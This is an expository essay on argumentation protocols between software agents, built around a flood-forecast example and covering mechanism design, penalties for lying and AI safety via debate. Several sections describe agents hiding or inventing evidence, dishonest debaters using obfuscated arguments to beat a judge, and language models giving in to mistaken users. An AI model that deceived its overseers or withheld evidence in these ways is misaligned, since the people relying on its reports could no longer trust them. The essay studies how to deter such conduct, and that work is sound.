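A confident agent can stop once it has found an argument. A careful agent also has to search in the same way for a stronger argument for the opposite claim. A thoughtful agent may have to find the attackers of its argument, then the arguments that attack those, and so on. Parsons and colleagues conclude that acceptability, the thoughtful agent's standard, is harder to determine than the other two standards, though they do not identify its exact complexity class.

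They also classify the problem of checking that an argument has no unnecessary premises as Π₂ᵖ-complete. This overstates the difficulty for actual arguments, because their proof uses premises that contradict one another, and the premises of an argument must be consistent. When the premises are consistent, a program can remove one at a time and check whether the rest still entail the conclusion. An argument with ten premises needs only ten checks.

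These are worst-case results, so a small knowledge base, or a large one with a simple structure, may cause no trouble. Restricting the language to Horn clauses, like the premises in the flood example, also helps because a program can check them quickly. Finding an argument then falls from Σ₂ᵖ into NP, where good solvers exist. But the agents could no longer state some facts, such as "either the gauge or the transmitter has failed".

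Challenging A also saves B work. Without A's reasons, B would have to search for its own argument for *f*. Once A has provided *g* and *g → f*, B only needs to check that they are consistent and entail *f*. That check is enough for a credulous B, but a cautious or skeptical B still has to search its own data for counterarguments.

An agent short of time might therefore speak first and check later. Parsons and colleagues suggest this as a reason to build confident agents, which can assert something reasonable and examine it further only if another agent won't accept it. This is sensible if a challenge is likely and a mistake would do little harm. It is risky if B might open a sluice as soon as it hears the forecast. A thoughtful agent can also do the same by accident, if it reaches its time limit before finding an attacker and then treats its argument as acceptable.

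### Asserting what one would not accept

The two attitudes of a single agent may not match. Parsons and colleagues say that an agent misleads another if it convinces it of something that it would not accept itself, and they call an agent "reliable" if it can assert only what it would accept. Whether an agent is reliable depends on its combination of attitudes:

| | Confident | Careful | Thoughtful |
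|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| Cautious | Not reliable | Reliable | Not reliable |
| Skeptical | Not reliable | Not reliable | Reliable |

The flood example shows why a cautious and thoughtful agent is not reliable. It may assert *¬f* based on the seasonal data, but it would not accept *¬f* from another agent because Flood is a stronger argument for *f*.

"Reliable" is a misleading name for this property, because credulous agents always have it simply by accepting any claim supported by an argument. Parsons and colleagues therefore set credulous agents aside and recommend two combinations, cautious with careful and skeptical with thoughtful. If both agents are skeptical and thoughtful, one can convince the other of *p* only if *p* is acceptable to both when the dialogue ends. Parsons and colleagues show that the agents' combined knowledge may still defeat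 *p*, and that the order in which the agents speak can affect what they accept.

### What B can tell from A's answer

All of these results assume that the agents apply the standards, but B cannot check whether A does, because it cannot see A's knowledge base. Suppose A is confident and has the maintenance data, which is strong evidence against a flood. A can still assert *f* and answer a challenge with *g* and *g → f*. If A were instead thoughtful and had never received the data, it would send the same messages, because its argument for a flood would be acceptable given what it knew. B therefore cannot tell whether A ignored the data or checked its argument against everything it had.

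A third version might have no gauge reading and invent *g*. The formal model excludes this by making each agent's commitment store part of its knowledge base, so that agents can assert only premises they have. Nothing enforces that rule in an open system, and Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prevent lying.

B can still detect some violations. If A has no argument to offer, it fails even the confident standard. B can also assert its own evidence, *s* and *s → ¬g*, which A must then take into account. A thoughtful A may go on asserting *f* only if it can answer this objection, for example by citing the report that a technician freed the gauge, or if it has a different argument for a flood. If A can produce neither, B knows that A is not applying the thoughtful standard. But B needs a protocol that lets it ask for A's answer to a particular objection. Prakken's reply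 tree allows this, whereas the protocols of Parsons and colleagues let B ask only for the support behind A's claims.

Defenders of this approach reply that B need not know which standard A applied. The quality of the argument from *g* and *g → f* doesn't depend on whether A believes it, doubts it or made it up. Parsons and McBurney accept that agents may lie, but point out that the hearer can ask for reasons and check them against what it knows. They argue that this makes claims easier to verify than FIPA's definitions do.

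If B can evaluate the argument for itself, the protocol need not refer to A's beliefs. In Prakken's framework, an agent may use a premise that isn't in its knowledge base, and the other agent can challenge that premise like any other. The drawback is that participants can filibuster. Designers can still build their own agents to be careful or thoughtful, but the protocol does not depend on other agents being so.

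The defenders' reply is convincing when B has relevant information. A skeptical B with the maintenance data rejects the forecast from all three versions of A. If B lacks that data and has nothing else against the forecast, it accepts the forecast from all three. Only A's own standard could then have stopped the bad forecast, and B cannot check that standard. B will often lack such information in information-seeking dialogues, because the agent that asks the question starts with no argument for or against the answer.

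## Incentives and judges as a guard against dishonest argument

Agent B sees only agent A's messages, so it cannot tell whether A left out evidence against its flood forecast. The fourth view assumes that agents argue to win. If A wants its forecast accepted, it will use whatever the rules of debate allow. The designer should therefore set rewards and penalties under which A does best by arguing honestly.

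### Tactical play

An agent can obey a protocol and still influence the outcome through what it says first or leaves out. An example from Parsons and colleagues, adapted here to the flood network, shows that this can happen even if both agents are thoughtful and skeptical. A knows that the gauge reads high (*g*) and that a high reading means a flood (*g → f*). It also knows that a dam upstream has closed its gates (*d*), but not why this matters. B knows that the river never overtops when those gates are closed (*d → ¬f*), but not that they are closed. Both agents trust *d* and *d → ¬f* more than the evidence from the gauge.

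A asserts *f*. When B asks for reasons, A gives *g* and *g → f*, and B accepts the forecast. Together the agents have strong evidence against a flood, but nothing obliges A to mention the dam. In this case A doesn't know that the dam is relevant. An agent whose operator wanted the farmland watered could leave out the dam deliberately.

The order of arguments can matter too. Suppose A knows that the lake behind the dam is full. A can predict a flood by arguing that a full lake means the spillway must be open, or that it means the main gates must be open. B knows that the spillway is open and that the operators never open both. If A starts with the spillway, B accepts the forecast. If A starts with the main gates, B can reply that they are shut, so by A's own rule the lake cannot be full. Both of A's arguments depend on the lake being full, so A can no longer persuade B even if it then brings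 up the spillway.

Parsons and colleagues leave it to the designer to decide whether these results are desirable. A designer who wants agents with rhetorical skill may welcome them. But tactical play is a fault if the protocol should work like an auction, where the result depends on how much the bidders value the goods and not on the order of their bids. The second view seems right for the sluice, because A's choice of opening argument has no effect on the river.

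Their remedy is to make agents accept exactly the claims that are acceptable given everything both of them know. This condition is sufficient for the order not to matter. They say it is also necessary, but it isn't, since a protocol under which nobody ever accepts anything also gives the same result in any order.

The agents could meet the condition by stating their entire knowledge bases, but this would be very inefficient. Parsons and colleagues would prefer them to state only what bears on the disputed claim, but found no systematic way to identify it. For example, A's information about the dam looks irrelevant until B supplies its rule. They fall back on adapting their second inquiry protocol, in which an agent can offer several rules at once. An agent would have to state every rule that might form the next step of a proof, and answer a challenge with every argument it has for the claim.

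This would help agents that leave things out by accident, but B still couldn't detect a deliberate omission.

### Making disclosure the best choice

In economics, mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desirable result. Rahwan and Larson (2008) applied it to debate in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*. In their model, each agent has a private set of arguments, and all agents simultaneously reveal as many of their own as they like. A fixed rule then computes the grounded extension, the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner accepts. Each agent wants as many of its own arguments as possible to be in that set.

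The mechanism is strategy-proof if revealing all its arguments is at least as good for an agent as any alternative, whatever the other agents reveal. Rahwan and Larson assume that an external verifier catches and removes agents that invent arguments, much as a court discredits a witness who commits perjury. The agents can then cheat only by hiding arguments, which Rahwan and Larson consider almost impossible to detect in practice.

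The following example has the same structure as theirs. Three agents hold these arguments:

- Flood (A's): the gauge reads high, so the river will overtop its bank.
- Road (A's): the gauge reads high, so the river road will close.
- Stuck (B's): the gauge has been stuck since noon, so it isn't registering a high level.
- Repaired (C's): a technician freed the gauge at six, so it isn't stuck.
- Absent (A's): the technician was in another town at six, so nobody freed the gauge.

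The attacks form a chain that splits at the end:

Absent → Repaired → Stuck → Flood and Road

The grounded extension depends on whether A reveals Absent.

| | A reveals everything | A hides Absent |
|---|---|---|
| First step, F(∅) | Absent | Repaired |
| Second step | Absent, Stuck | Repaired, Flood, Road |
| Number of A's arguments accepted | 1 | 2 |

A does better by hiding its evidence about the technician. It reveals only arguments it really has, its public record is consistent, and it can give reasons for all its claims. B could challenge each of those claims without learning where the technician was.

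A benefits from hiding an argument here because one of A's arguments works against two others. One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. The path from Absent to Flood has three attacks, so Absent indirectly defeats Flood. Rahwan and Larson prove that the mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. Their proof uses the fact that adding an argument to the graph can remove an accepted argument only if the new one directly or indirectly defeats it. If none of A's arguments defeats another in either way, revealing one more cannot stop any of the others from being accepted, and may help them.

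Rahwan and Larson also claim the converse, that the mechanism is strategy-proof only under this condition. But their proof gives a single graph that violates the condition and rewards hiding, which doesn't show that all such graphs do. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, describes a graph that violates the condition but doesn't reward hiding. In the flood example, suppose A can also show that the gauge cannot have been stuck, because the display has been moving all afternoon, and nobody can dispute this. This new argument defeats Stuck whether or not Repaired survives. A now loses nothing by revealing Absent, although Absent still indirectly defeats Flood.

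Rahwan and colleagues also replace the assumption that agents want as many of their arguments accepted as possible, which they say is rarely true in practice. More often, an agent wants one focal argument accepted and uses the rest to support it. Under this assumption, the mechanism is strategy-proof if none of an agent's arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument.

This requirement is weaker, but a designer will often be unable to check it. The path from Absent to Flood runs through arguments that belong to B and C. To rule out such paths, the designer would have to know every argument that any agent might produce. That may be possible in a small network with a fixed set of sensors and rules, but not in one that anybody can join.

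### Agents that invent arguments

Rahwan and colleagues then remove the verifier, so agents can make up arguments. To keep the mechanism strategy-proof, they add a second condition that no argument an agent lacks may directly or indirectly defend that agent's focal argument. One argument defends another if a path with an even number of attacks leads from the first to the second, like the path of two attacks from Repaired to Flood.

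The flood example does not meet this condition. A doesn't have the technician's report, but the report would help its forecast, so A could gain by inventing one. The condition fails whenever another agent might have evidence that would help A, and that possibility is one of the main reasons agents exchange arguments. In most useful debates, then, the rule that computes the winners cannot remove the incentive to invent evidence, so somebody has to check the evidence.

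The mechanism may also have to break a deadlock, because each side can have its own preferred extension. Pan, Larson and Rahwan show in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that, in general, no strategy-proof mechanism can choose between these extensions without bias.

### Agents that want to share what they know

Agents in an inquiry may have no reason to hide anything, because they all want the answer. Fan and Toni model this through payoffs in *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*. An agent loses one point for each relevant item it withholds and one for each item it states but doesn't have. It therefore scores at most zero, by disclosing everything relevant and inventing nothing. Fan and Toni prove that this is its best strategy whatever the other agent does.

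They illustrate an inquiry with two jurors from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, who must decide whether a murder trial has proved a boy guilty. One juror knows that the second witness contradicted the first, and that poor eyesight would discredit the second. The other juror knows that the second witness has poor eyesight. The jurors must combine these facts to dismiss both witnesses and acquit the boy. The model does not account for the second witness's poor eyesight also weakening the contradiction. The other juror also knows that the second witness is blond, but has no reason to mention this because it is irrelevant to the verdict.

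Fan and Toni assume that the answering agent in an information-seeking dialogue wants to convey information for the claim but not against it. If B asks A about a flood, A reports the gauge's high reading but need not add that the gauge is stuck. An agent deciding whether to open a sluice would do better to start the kind of inquiry in which both sides also disclose objections.

These results follow almost directly from their assumptions, since an agent that loses points for every omission will disclose everything. They are useful to an organisation that builds all the agents and can program them to value disclosure. If A's operator has its own interests, someone else would have to impose the penalty, and would need to know what A withheld.

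### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a lie earns A an amount *G* if nobody exposes it. With probability *c* somebody does, and A then forfeits the gain and pays a penalty *L*. On average, the lie earns A

(1 − *c*)*G* − *cL*

If honesty earns A nothing extra, lying is unprofitable when this amount is negative, which means that

*L* > *G*(1 − *c*)/*c*

To deter dishonest argument, the penalty must be more than four times the gain if the chance of exposure is 20%. At 50% it only has to exceed the gain, but at 5% it has to be more than 19 times as large.

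The formula assumes that A loses the gain if the lie is exposed. But if A lied to get farmland watered and the lie is exposed the next morning, the water can't be taken back. A then keeps *G* whether or not the lie is exposed, so the penalty must exceed *G*/*c*, which is five times the gain at a 20% chance of exposure.

If honest claims are sometimes penalised by mistake, deterring lies requires a larger penalty. Let *e* be the chance that an honest claim brings the same penalty as a lie. A now loses *eL* on average when it is honest, so the penalty must exceed *G*(1 − *c*)/(*c* − *e*). If the authority penalises 20% of lies and 10% of honest claims, the penalty must be more than eight times the gain. If it penalises honest claims as often as lies, no penalty will deter lying. Honest agents might also stop issuing warnings to avoid being penalised by mistake, so the authority might have to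 pay for accurate ones.

*c* can be above zero only if someone other than A can show whoever imposes the penalty that A lied. B's accusation alone is not enough, because B may gain from a false one. A dry night would show only that A's forecast was wrong, so the flood authority would need evidence, perhaps from A's logs, that A did not believe the forecast. To punish A for hiding an argument, the authority would need to show that A had the data about the technician.

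The authority could instead penalise every false forecast, since falsity is much easier to establish. This would punish honest agents whose gauges stick, though it might encourage their operators to maintain the gauges. Under either policy, A's operator must have something to lose. If it can abandon A and reconnect under another name, the authority can enforce a penalty only by taking it from a deposit collected in advance.

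### Debate before a judge

A designer can also raise the chance of exposure by rewarding somebody for finding the lie. The rule that decides a debate need not be formal, and Rahwan and Larson, in a chapter on argumentation and game theory, give a judge's attitude as an example. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) combines these two ideas in a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to answer directly. Two agents each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

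To show how much a judge might learn this way, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A single agent can convince this judge of the answers to NP problems by supplying proofs for it to check. A debate with two statements can settle problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the class that includes finding an argument for a claim. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length and both sides play optimally, the judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

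Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose A claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. A must say how many of the seven are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. At least one of these counts must be false, so B picks a false one, and A must then divide that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Primes A claims | Actual primes |
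|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check A's additions and then find out whether 15 is prime. Halving the range four times is enough to narrow 16 numbers to one, and halving it a hundred times would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. If A had given the right total, B would have had no way to win.

The judge may not need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of it the judge must inspect. One agent writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed gate and three to check it. More generally, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently,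 the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

### What the judge depends on

All these results assume that debaters always find the best move. Irving and colleagues hope that agents that play almost optimally would also be honest, but admit that they have no solid argument for this. The two sides must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger A could tell lies that B cannot refute. A designer who trains both agents can use one model for both sides, but in the flood network A and B come from different organisations and may be far from equal.

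Human judges may reject a valid argument because they already disbelieve its conclusion, and they may not understand the terms of a technical dispute.

The judge must also be able to settle the last point of disagreement. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. If A has the only gauge on the river and nobody can inspect it, a debate about the water level would leave the judge with one agent's word against the other's.

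"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple test in which the judge does receive facts. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. They could not falsify the pixels. From six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of debates if the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer. This difference supports keeping a public record of each agent's claims, at least where the agents cannot fake the evidence.

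### Flaws that are too costly to find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying the problem in 2020. Debaters defending a wrong answer could build long, complicated chains of argument, known as obfuscated arguments, that their opponents could not refute simply and concisely.

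Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the problem with another example about primes. Agent A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains an actual factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, so it has to guess. A then divides the chosen range again, and B will almost certainly end up disputing a range that contains no factor. A wins although both agents know that its answer is wrong.

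Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing who has to find the flaw. A, now called the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. B, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. A then picks one and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A is rewarded if it is right about the direction of B's error and penalised if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of that error. A human judges the last claim.

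For example, suppose A searches only up to the square root of the number, and exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. B says that each claim has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. A picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If the debate settled that claim correctly, A would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average gain of zero. A could expect to gain only if it knew where the factor was. A also gets an initial reward if its answer agrees with B's overall estimate, but B has run the quick test and gives the number almost no chance of being prime.

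Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can in this way limit a dishonest prover to almost no reward on average, without much more computing power than the prover has. But the computation required rises steeply with the number of smaller claims at each step. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time.

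An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument. Suppose each smaller claim has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the chance that these errors change its conclusion is at most *ρε*, so a low *ρ* means a robust argument. For example, the claim that most studies of a drug support it has a *ρ* of 4 if two-thirds of them do. An argument that depends on all ten of its premises has a *ρ* of 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a smaller reward as *ρ* grows. If the argument divides three times in a row, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 for a *ρ* of 4 and 1/10,000 for a *ρ* of 10, and B needs more computing power to keep a dishonest prover's reward below such a small amount.

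An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

If A has a true claim but no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects the claim, because it cannot distinguish an unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable when the aim is to avoid training an AI system to give false answers. In the flood network, the rejected claim could be a correct warning that depends on a single gauge, and B would keep the sluice shut while the river rose towards the town.

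## Whether a claim that survives challenge is true

Agents in a debate can reject a correct flood warning because it depends on a single gauge. Agent A's forecast may also withstand every question agent B asks and still be false.

Whether a claim that survives challenge is true matters most if one agent relies on another's reasons, or on opponents who are rewarded for exposing the other agent's errors. Both approaches assume that a claim that survives challenge is more likely to be true than one that nobody has challenged.

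### What a complete inquiry guarantees

The assumption that a claim is true if it survives challenge looks safest in an inquiry, where the agents want the answer and have no reason to hide anything, but even there they can miss it. In the protocol of Parsons and colleagues, an inquiry could end before the agent with the crucial premise had a chance to state it. Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, designed a two-agent system that avoids this problem.

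Their system has two kinds of dialogue. In an argument inquiry, the agents combine their beliefs to build an argument that neither could build alone. In a warrant inquiry, they decide whether an argument stands. They put it at the root of a tree, attach the arguments against it, then the arguments against those, and so on. The agents can start an argument inquiry inside a warrant inquiry, which lets them find objections that neither holds in full.

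In the earlier example of the dam, B accepted A's forecast because each agent knew only one of the two facts that together count against it. In a warrant inquiry, the agents would combine the two facts and add the resulting objection to the tree. Both agents trust these facts more than the gauge, so the objection would defeat the forecast.

Most protocols list the legal moves and let the agents choose among them. Black and Hunter also provide a strategy that picks exactly one move each time. The outcome then depends only on the rules and the agents' beliefs, not on tactics. They intended it for medicine, where specialists hold different parts of the relevant knowledge and a wrong conclusion can harm a patient.

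To say what the right outcome is, they imagine a single agent that holds the beliefs of both participants. Write Σ_A for A's beliefs and Σ_B for B's. Black and Hunter prove that their dialogues have two properties:

- Soundness: if the dialogue reaches a result, the single agent would reach it from Σ_A ∪ Σ_B.
- Completeness: if the single agent would reach a result from Σ_A ∪ Σ_B, the dialogue reaches it too.

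The agents could get the same results by sharing all their beliefs, but privacy concerns may prevent this, and large belief bases take a lot of bandwidth to send. In the dialogue, they share only beliefs that could be relevant to the topic.

This guarantee is strong, but it covers only whether the outcome matches the agents' beliefs, not whether the river floods. If the inquiry supports a flood and the river stays within its banks, the error came from what went into the dialogue: a belief was false, a relevant fact was missing, the agents trusted the wrong evidence more, or a rule that usually holds had an exception that night. The guarantee also requires both agents to follow the strategy, so it no longer holds if A keeps quiet about the dam.

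### A false premise that nobody can attack

Suppose the gauge has stuck at a high reading, the river has dropped, and neither A nor B has the maintenance data. Both believe that the gauge is registering a high level. B questions A anyway:

- B asks why there will be a flood. A cites the high level at the gauge and the rule that a high level means a flood.
- B asks why A thinks the level is high. A answers that the display has read high since noon.
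- B asks why it should trust the display. A answers that the gauge passed its inspection last month.

The last two of A's three answers are true, and B has no argument against any of the three. The two agents' combined beliefs contain an argument for a flood and none against it. A sound and complete inquiry must therefore support the flood forecast, even though the forecast is false.

In some protocols, B would not even reach the second question. *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue* (Parsons and Sklar, 2005) gives a sample dialogue in which the hearer accepts a premise immediately because the hearer already has an acceptable argument for it. Agents are thus least likely to examine a premise that they both believe.

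Ten more monitors would make no difference if they all read the same gauge, but one agent with the maintenance log would be enough to defeat the argument. B needs other participants to supply evidence it doesn't have, and the number of participants is a poor guide to whether they can.

The agents can also share a gap in their knowledge instead of a false belief. McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *Determining Error Bounds for Hypothesis Tests in Risk Assessment*, mention thalidomide. The drug's makers tested it on people and animals before releasing it, but none of the trials included pregnant subjects, presumably because nobody had thought of a danger specific to them. A critic could have challenged every result from those trials without discovering the harm the drug did to unborn children.

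Some standards for surviving challenge are so lenient that a claim and its contrary can both meet them. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, describe dialogues that are sound and complete relative to formal rules for accepting arguments. Their example concerns a university's contradictory records about a man called Victor, which contain five facts:

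- Victor teaches the KD course.
- Victor teaches the KR course.
- Victor is a teaching assistant on the KD course.
- KD is an undergraduate course.
- KR is a graduate course.

Under the university's rules, anyone who teaches a course is a lecturer, and anyone who teaches a graduate course is a full professor and therefore a researcher. A teaching assistant on an undergraduate course can't be a lecturer or a researcher. One participant claims that Victor is a researcher because he teaches KR. A second objects that Victor is a teaching assistant. The first replies that Victor teaches KD, so he is a lecturer and can't be a teaching assistant, and the second concedes. But the second participant could have defended "Victor is a teaching assistant" just as successfully in a dialogue about that claim.

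One can see how weak this kind of success is by listing the largest sets of facts that are consistent with the rules. There are three:

| Facts kept | What follows about Victor |
|---|---|
| All except that he is a teaching assistant on KD | He is a researcher |
| All except that KD is an undergraduate course | He is a researcher |
| Only that he is a teaching assistant on KD, and the levels of the two courses | He is a teaching assistant |

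Ho and Schlobach call an answer "possible" if it follows from at least one such set and "plausible" if it follows from all of them. Both claims about Victor are possible, but neither is plausible. An agent told only that a claim was successfully defended should find out which standard the dialogue used.

### Why agents converge

If A and B keep talking, one might hope that they will gradually correct each other. Parsons and Sklar study how agents' beliefs change over a series of dialogues. After each one, an agent adds to its beliefs every proposition for which it has newly gained an acceptable argument. They measure agreement between two sets of beliefs, S₁ and S₂, as the share of all the beliefs that both agents hold:

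DA(S₁, S₂) = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

Whether agents come to agree depends on whether they have to explain themselves. In one version of the protocol, an agent rejects any claim it finds unacceptable without giving a reason or asking for one. Parsons and Sklar show that agreement then never increases, however often the agents talk. In what they call an open-mouthed dialogue, an agent must challenge a claim or assert the opposite before rejecting it, which brings out the reasons on both sides. The two agents then reach the same verdict on the claim. Over many such dialogues on different subjects, agreement approaches 1, provided that the agents are never deadlocked over anything they assert.

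In the flood case, suppose A believes that the gauge registers a high level, that a high level means a flood, and that there will be a flood, while B believes only the second of these. They share one belief out of three, so their agreement is 1/3. A gives its reasons, B has no objection and adds the other two beliefs, and agreement rises to 1. Agreement would rise just as much if the gauge were stuck, but B would then have gone from having no opinion about a flood to having a false one.

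The condition about deadlock also excludes every case in which one agent refutes the other. Parsons and Sklar introduce deadlock for disputes between equally entrenched beliefs, in which people "agree to disagree", but their definition is broader. It counts two agents as deadlocked over a claim whenever one of them has an argument for it that is acceptable given that agent's own beliefs but not once the two combine their beliefs. When B's maintenance data defeat A's forecast, A and B are formally deadlocked, although B has the better evidence. The theorem therefore covers only agents that fill gaps in each other's knowledge without correcting each other's mistakes.

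The update rule has the same limitation because it only adds beliefs. A would accept that the gauge is not registering a high level but keep its old belief that it is. Parsons and Sklar leave removing beliefs to future work.

### The verdict of a debate and the state of the world

Some researchers reply that nobody can compare a claim directly with the world, so the outcome of a well-run debate is the best available standard. McBurney and Parsons, in *Risk Agoras* (2000), build this idea into a system for debating whether a chemical causes cancer. They adopt a model of science as a conversation between an investigator, Nature and a sceptical community. Nature replies to experiments, but only the community can interpret the replies. The system therefore gives Nature its own commitment store and fills it according to the state of the debate.

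Each claim in Nature's store has one of six labels. A claim is "Open" if nobody has given an argument for it, "Supported" once somebody has, and "Plausible" if the argument's premises are consistent. It is "Probable" if, in addition, nobody has argued for the opposite conclusion, and "Confirmed" if nobody has attacked the premises either. "Certain" is for logical truths. Applied to the flood forecast, the rules give these labels:

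| Latest contribution | Label of "the river will overtop tonight" |
|---|---|
| None | Open |
| A cites the gauge and the rule | Confirmed |
| B argues that the gauge is stuck | Probable |
| B argues that the river is usually low at this time of year | Plausible |
| A cites the technician who freed the gauge | Plausible |

The river may have been rising or falling throughout. The last row also shows that the labels depend on whether an objection exists, not on how good it is. A's reply about the technician defeats the claim that the gauge is stuck, but the attack stays on the record and still counts. The same thing happens in an example from McBurney and Parsons. One participant argues that a chemical causes cancer in people because it does so in rats. Another replies that the human body produces the chemical naturally and that such chemicals don't cause cancer. A third points out that rats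 also produce it naturally and still get cancer from it. This answers the objection well, but the original claim stays at "Plausible".

McBurney and Parsons call a claim "defeasibly true" if it is "Confirmed", and prove that their procedure identifies exactly these claims, provided that somebody eventually states every argument there is. They say that the label is a proxy for the scientific community's opinion. The theorem therefore shows that the system correctly represents that opinion, but not that inquiry finds the truth.

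*Representing Epistemic Uncertainty by Means of Dialectical Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2001) examines how far one can trust a debate that is still in progress. It compares a snapshot of the debate with its position in the long run, and proves a result that resembles Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's standard theory of statistical testing. In that theory, a scientist draws a conclusion about a whole population from a sample. The sample can mislead, but under suitable assumptions the scientist can limit how often this happens.

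The snapshot is like a sample, and the long-run debate is like the population. A result of this kind can reassure B that tonight's verdict is unlikely to be overturned later, but the final verdict may still be false. If nobody ever inspects the gauge, the debate may settle permanently on a flood that never happened. In practice, somebody would look at the river the next morning. The main reason for optimism about the long run is that new observations like this give an inquiry a chance to correct itself, but B has to decide about the sluice before morning.

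Philosophers have had a similar dispute about pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion under rules for resolving a difference of opinion. Critics object that its goal is consensus, when it should be truth or justified belief. Botting, in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, argues that discussions under these rules will in the long run arrive at well-founded positions, provided we understand the theory as a theory of criticism. That condition seems right. A group that reaches consensus by looking for faults has better reason to trust it than one that agrees because everyone wants to finish, although it can find only the faults that its evidence reveals.

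### What agreement is worth

B may consult several agents, hoping to make up for the limits of any one of them. This helps less if they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five agents this rises to about 84%, and with eleven to about 92%. But if the agents always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many agents there are.

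Real groups usually fall between full dependence and full independence. If the three agents answer as a single agent on half of all occasions and independently on the other half, the majority is right about 74% of the time. A shared source also limits how accurate the majority can be. If every agent believes the same gauge and it misleads them on one night in ten, no majority can be right on more than 90% of nights.

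When three independent agents all give the same answer, the chance that they are right is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%, because independent agents seldom all make the same mistake. When three copies of one program agree, the chance is still 70%. B can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone, so it needs information about where the agents got their data and who built them. For agents built on language models, whether two of them run on the same model would also be relevant.

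Agents' votes can stop being independent when the agents talk to each other. Once A has convinced B and C, a tally of their three votes counts A's evidence three times. B should therefore collect the votes before the agents talk.

### When talking beats voting

If a vote among three answers already raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, a discussion has to do better than that to be worthwhile. An experimenter who compares discussion only with a single agent will attribute to discussion a gain that comes from having three answers.

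A simple model shows what discussion has to achieve. Three independent agents, each right 70% of the time, state their answers and then talk until they agree. If they agree at the start, nothing changes. If one disagrees with the other two, the group adopts the majority's answer unless the lone agent convinces the other two. Let *x* be the chance that a lone agent with the right answer convinces the others, and *y* the chance that a lone agent with the wrong answer does.

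Two agents are right and one is wrong 44.1% of the time, and one is right and two are wrong 18.9% of the time. Accuracy after the discussion is therefore

0.784 − 0.441*y* + 0.189*x*

| *x*: a lone right agent prevails | *y*: a lone wrong agent prevails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 78.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 79.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 70.8% |
| Always | Never | 97.3% |

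In the third row, a lone agent is twice as persuasive when it is right as when it is wrong, but discussion still does slightly worse than a vote because the lone agent is more often wrong. Discussion beats the vote only if *x* is more than 0.441/0.189, or about 2.3, times as large as *y*. If each agent is right 90% of the time, *x* has to be more than nine times as large as *y*. More accurate agents therefore make it harder for discussion to improve on a vote, because a lone dissenter among them is usually wrong.

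The agents in the fourth row respond to confidence or persistence, not to the quality of the reasons, and lose nearly all the benefit of having three opinions. Language models have shown this weakness with human users. In the *MultiChallenge* conversation about an e-reader, most leading models of the time gave in to the mistaken user. An agent that gave in to another agent in this way would raise *y* whenever the other agent was wrong.

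The last row shows how much discussion could help in principle. The value of *x* is likely to be high when the correct agent can show the others evidence they can check. For example, one monitor with the maintenance log can convince two that rely on the gauge. If it has only a different opinion, the others have little reason to change their answers.

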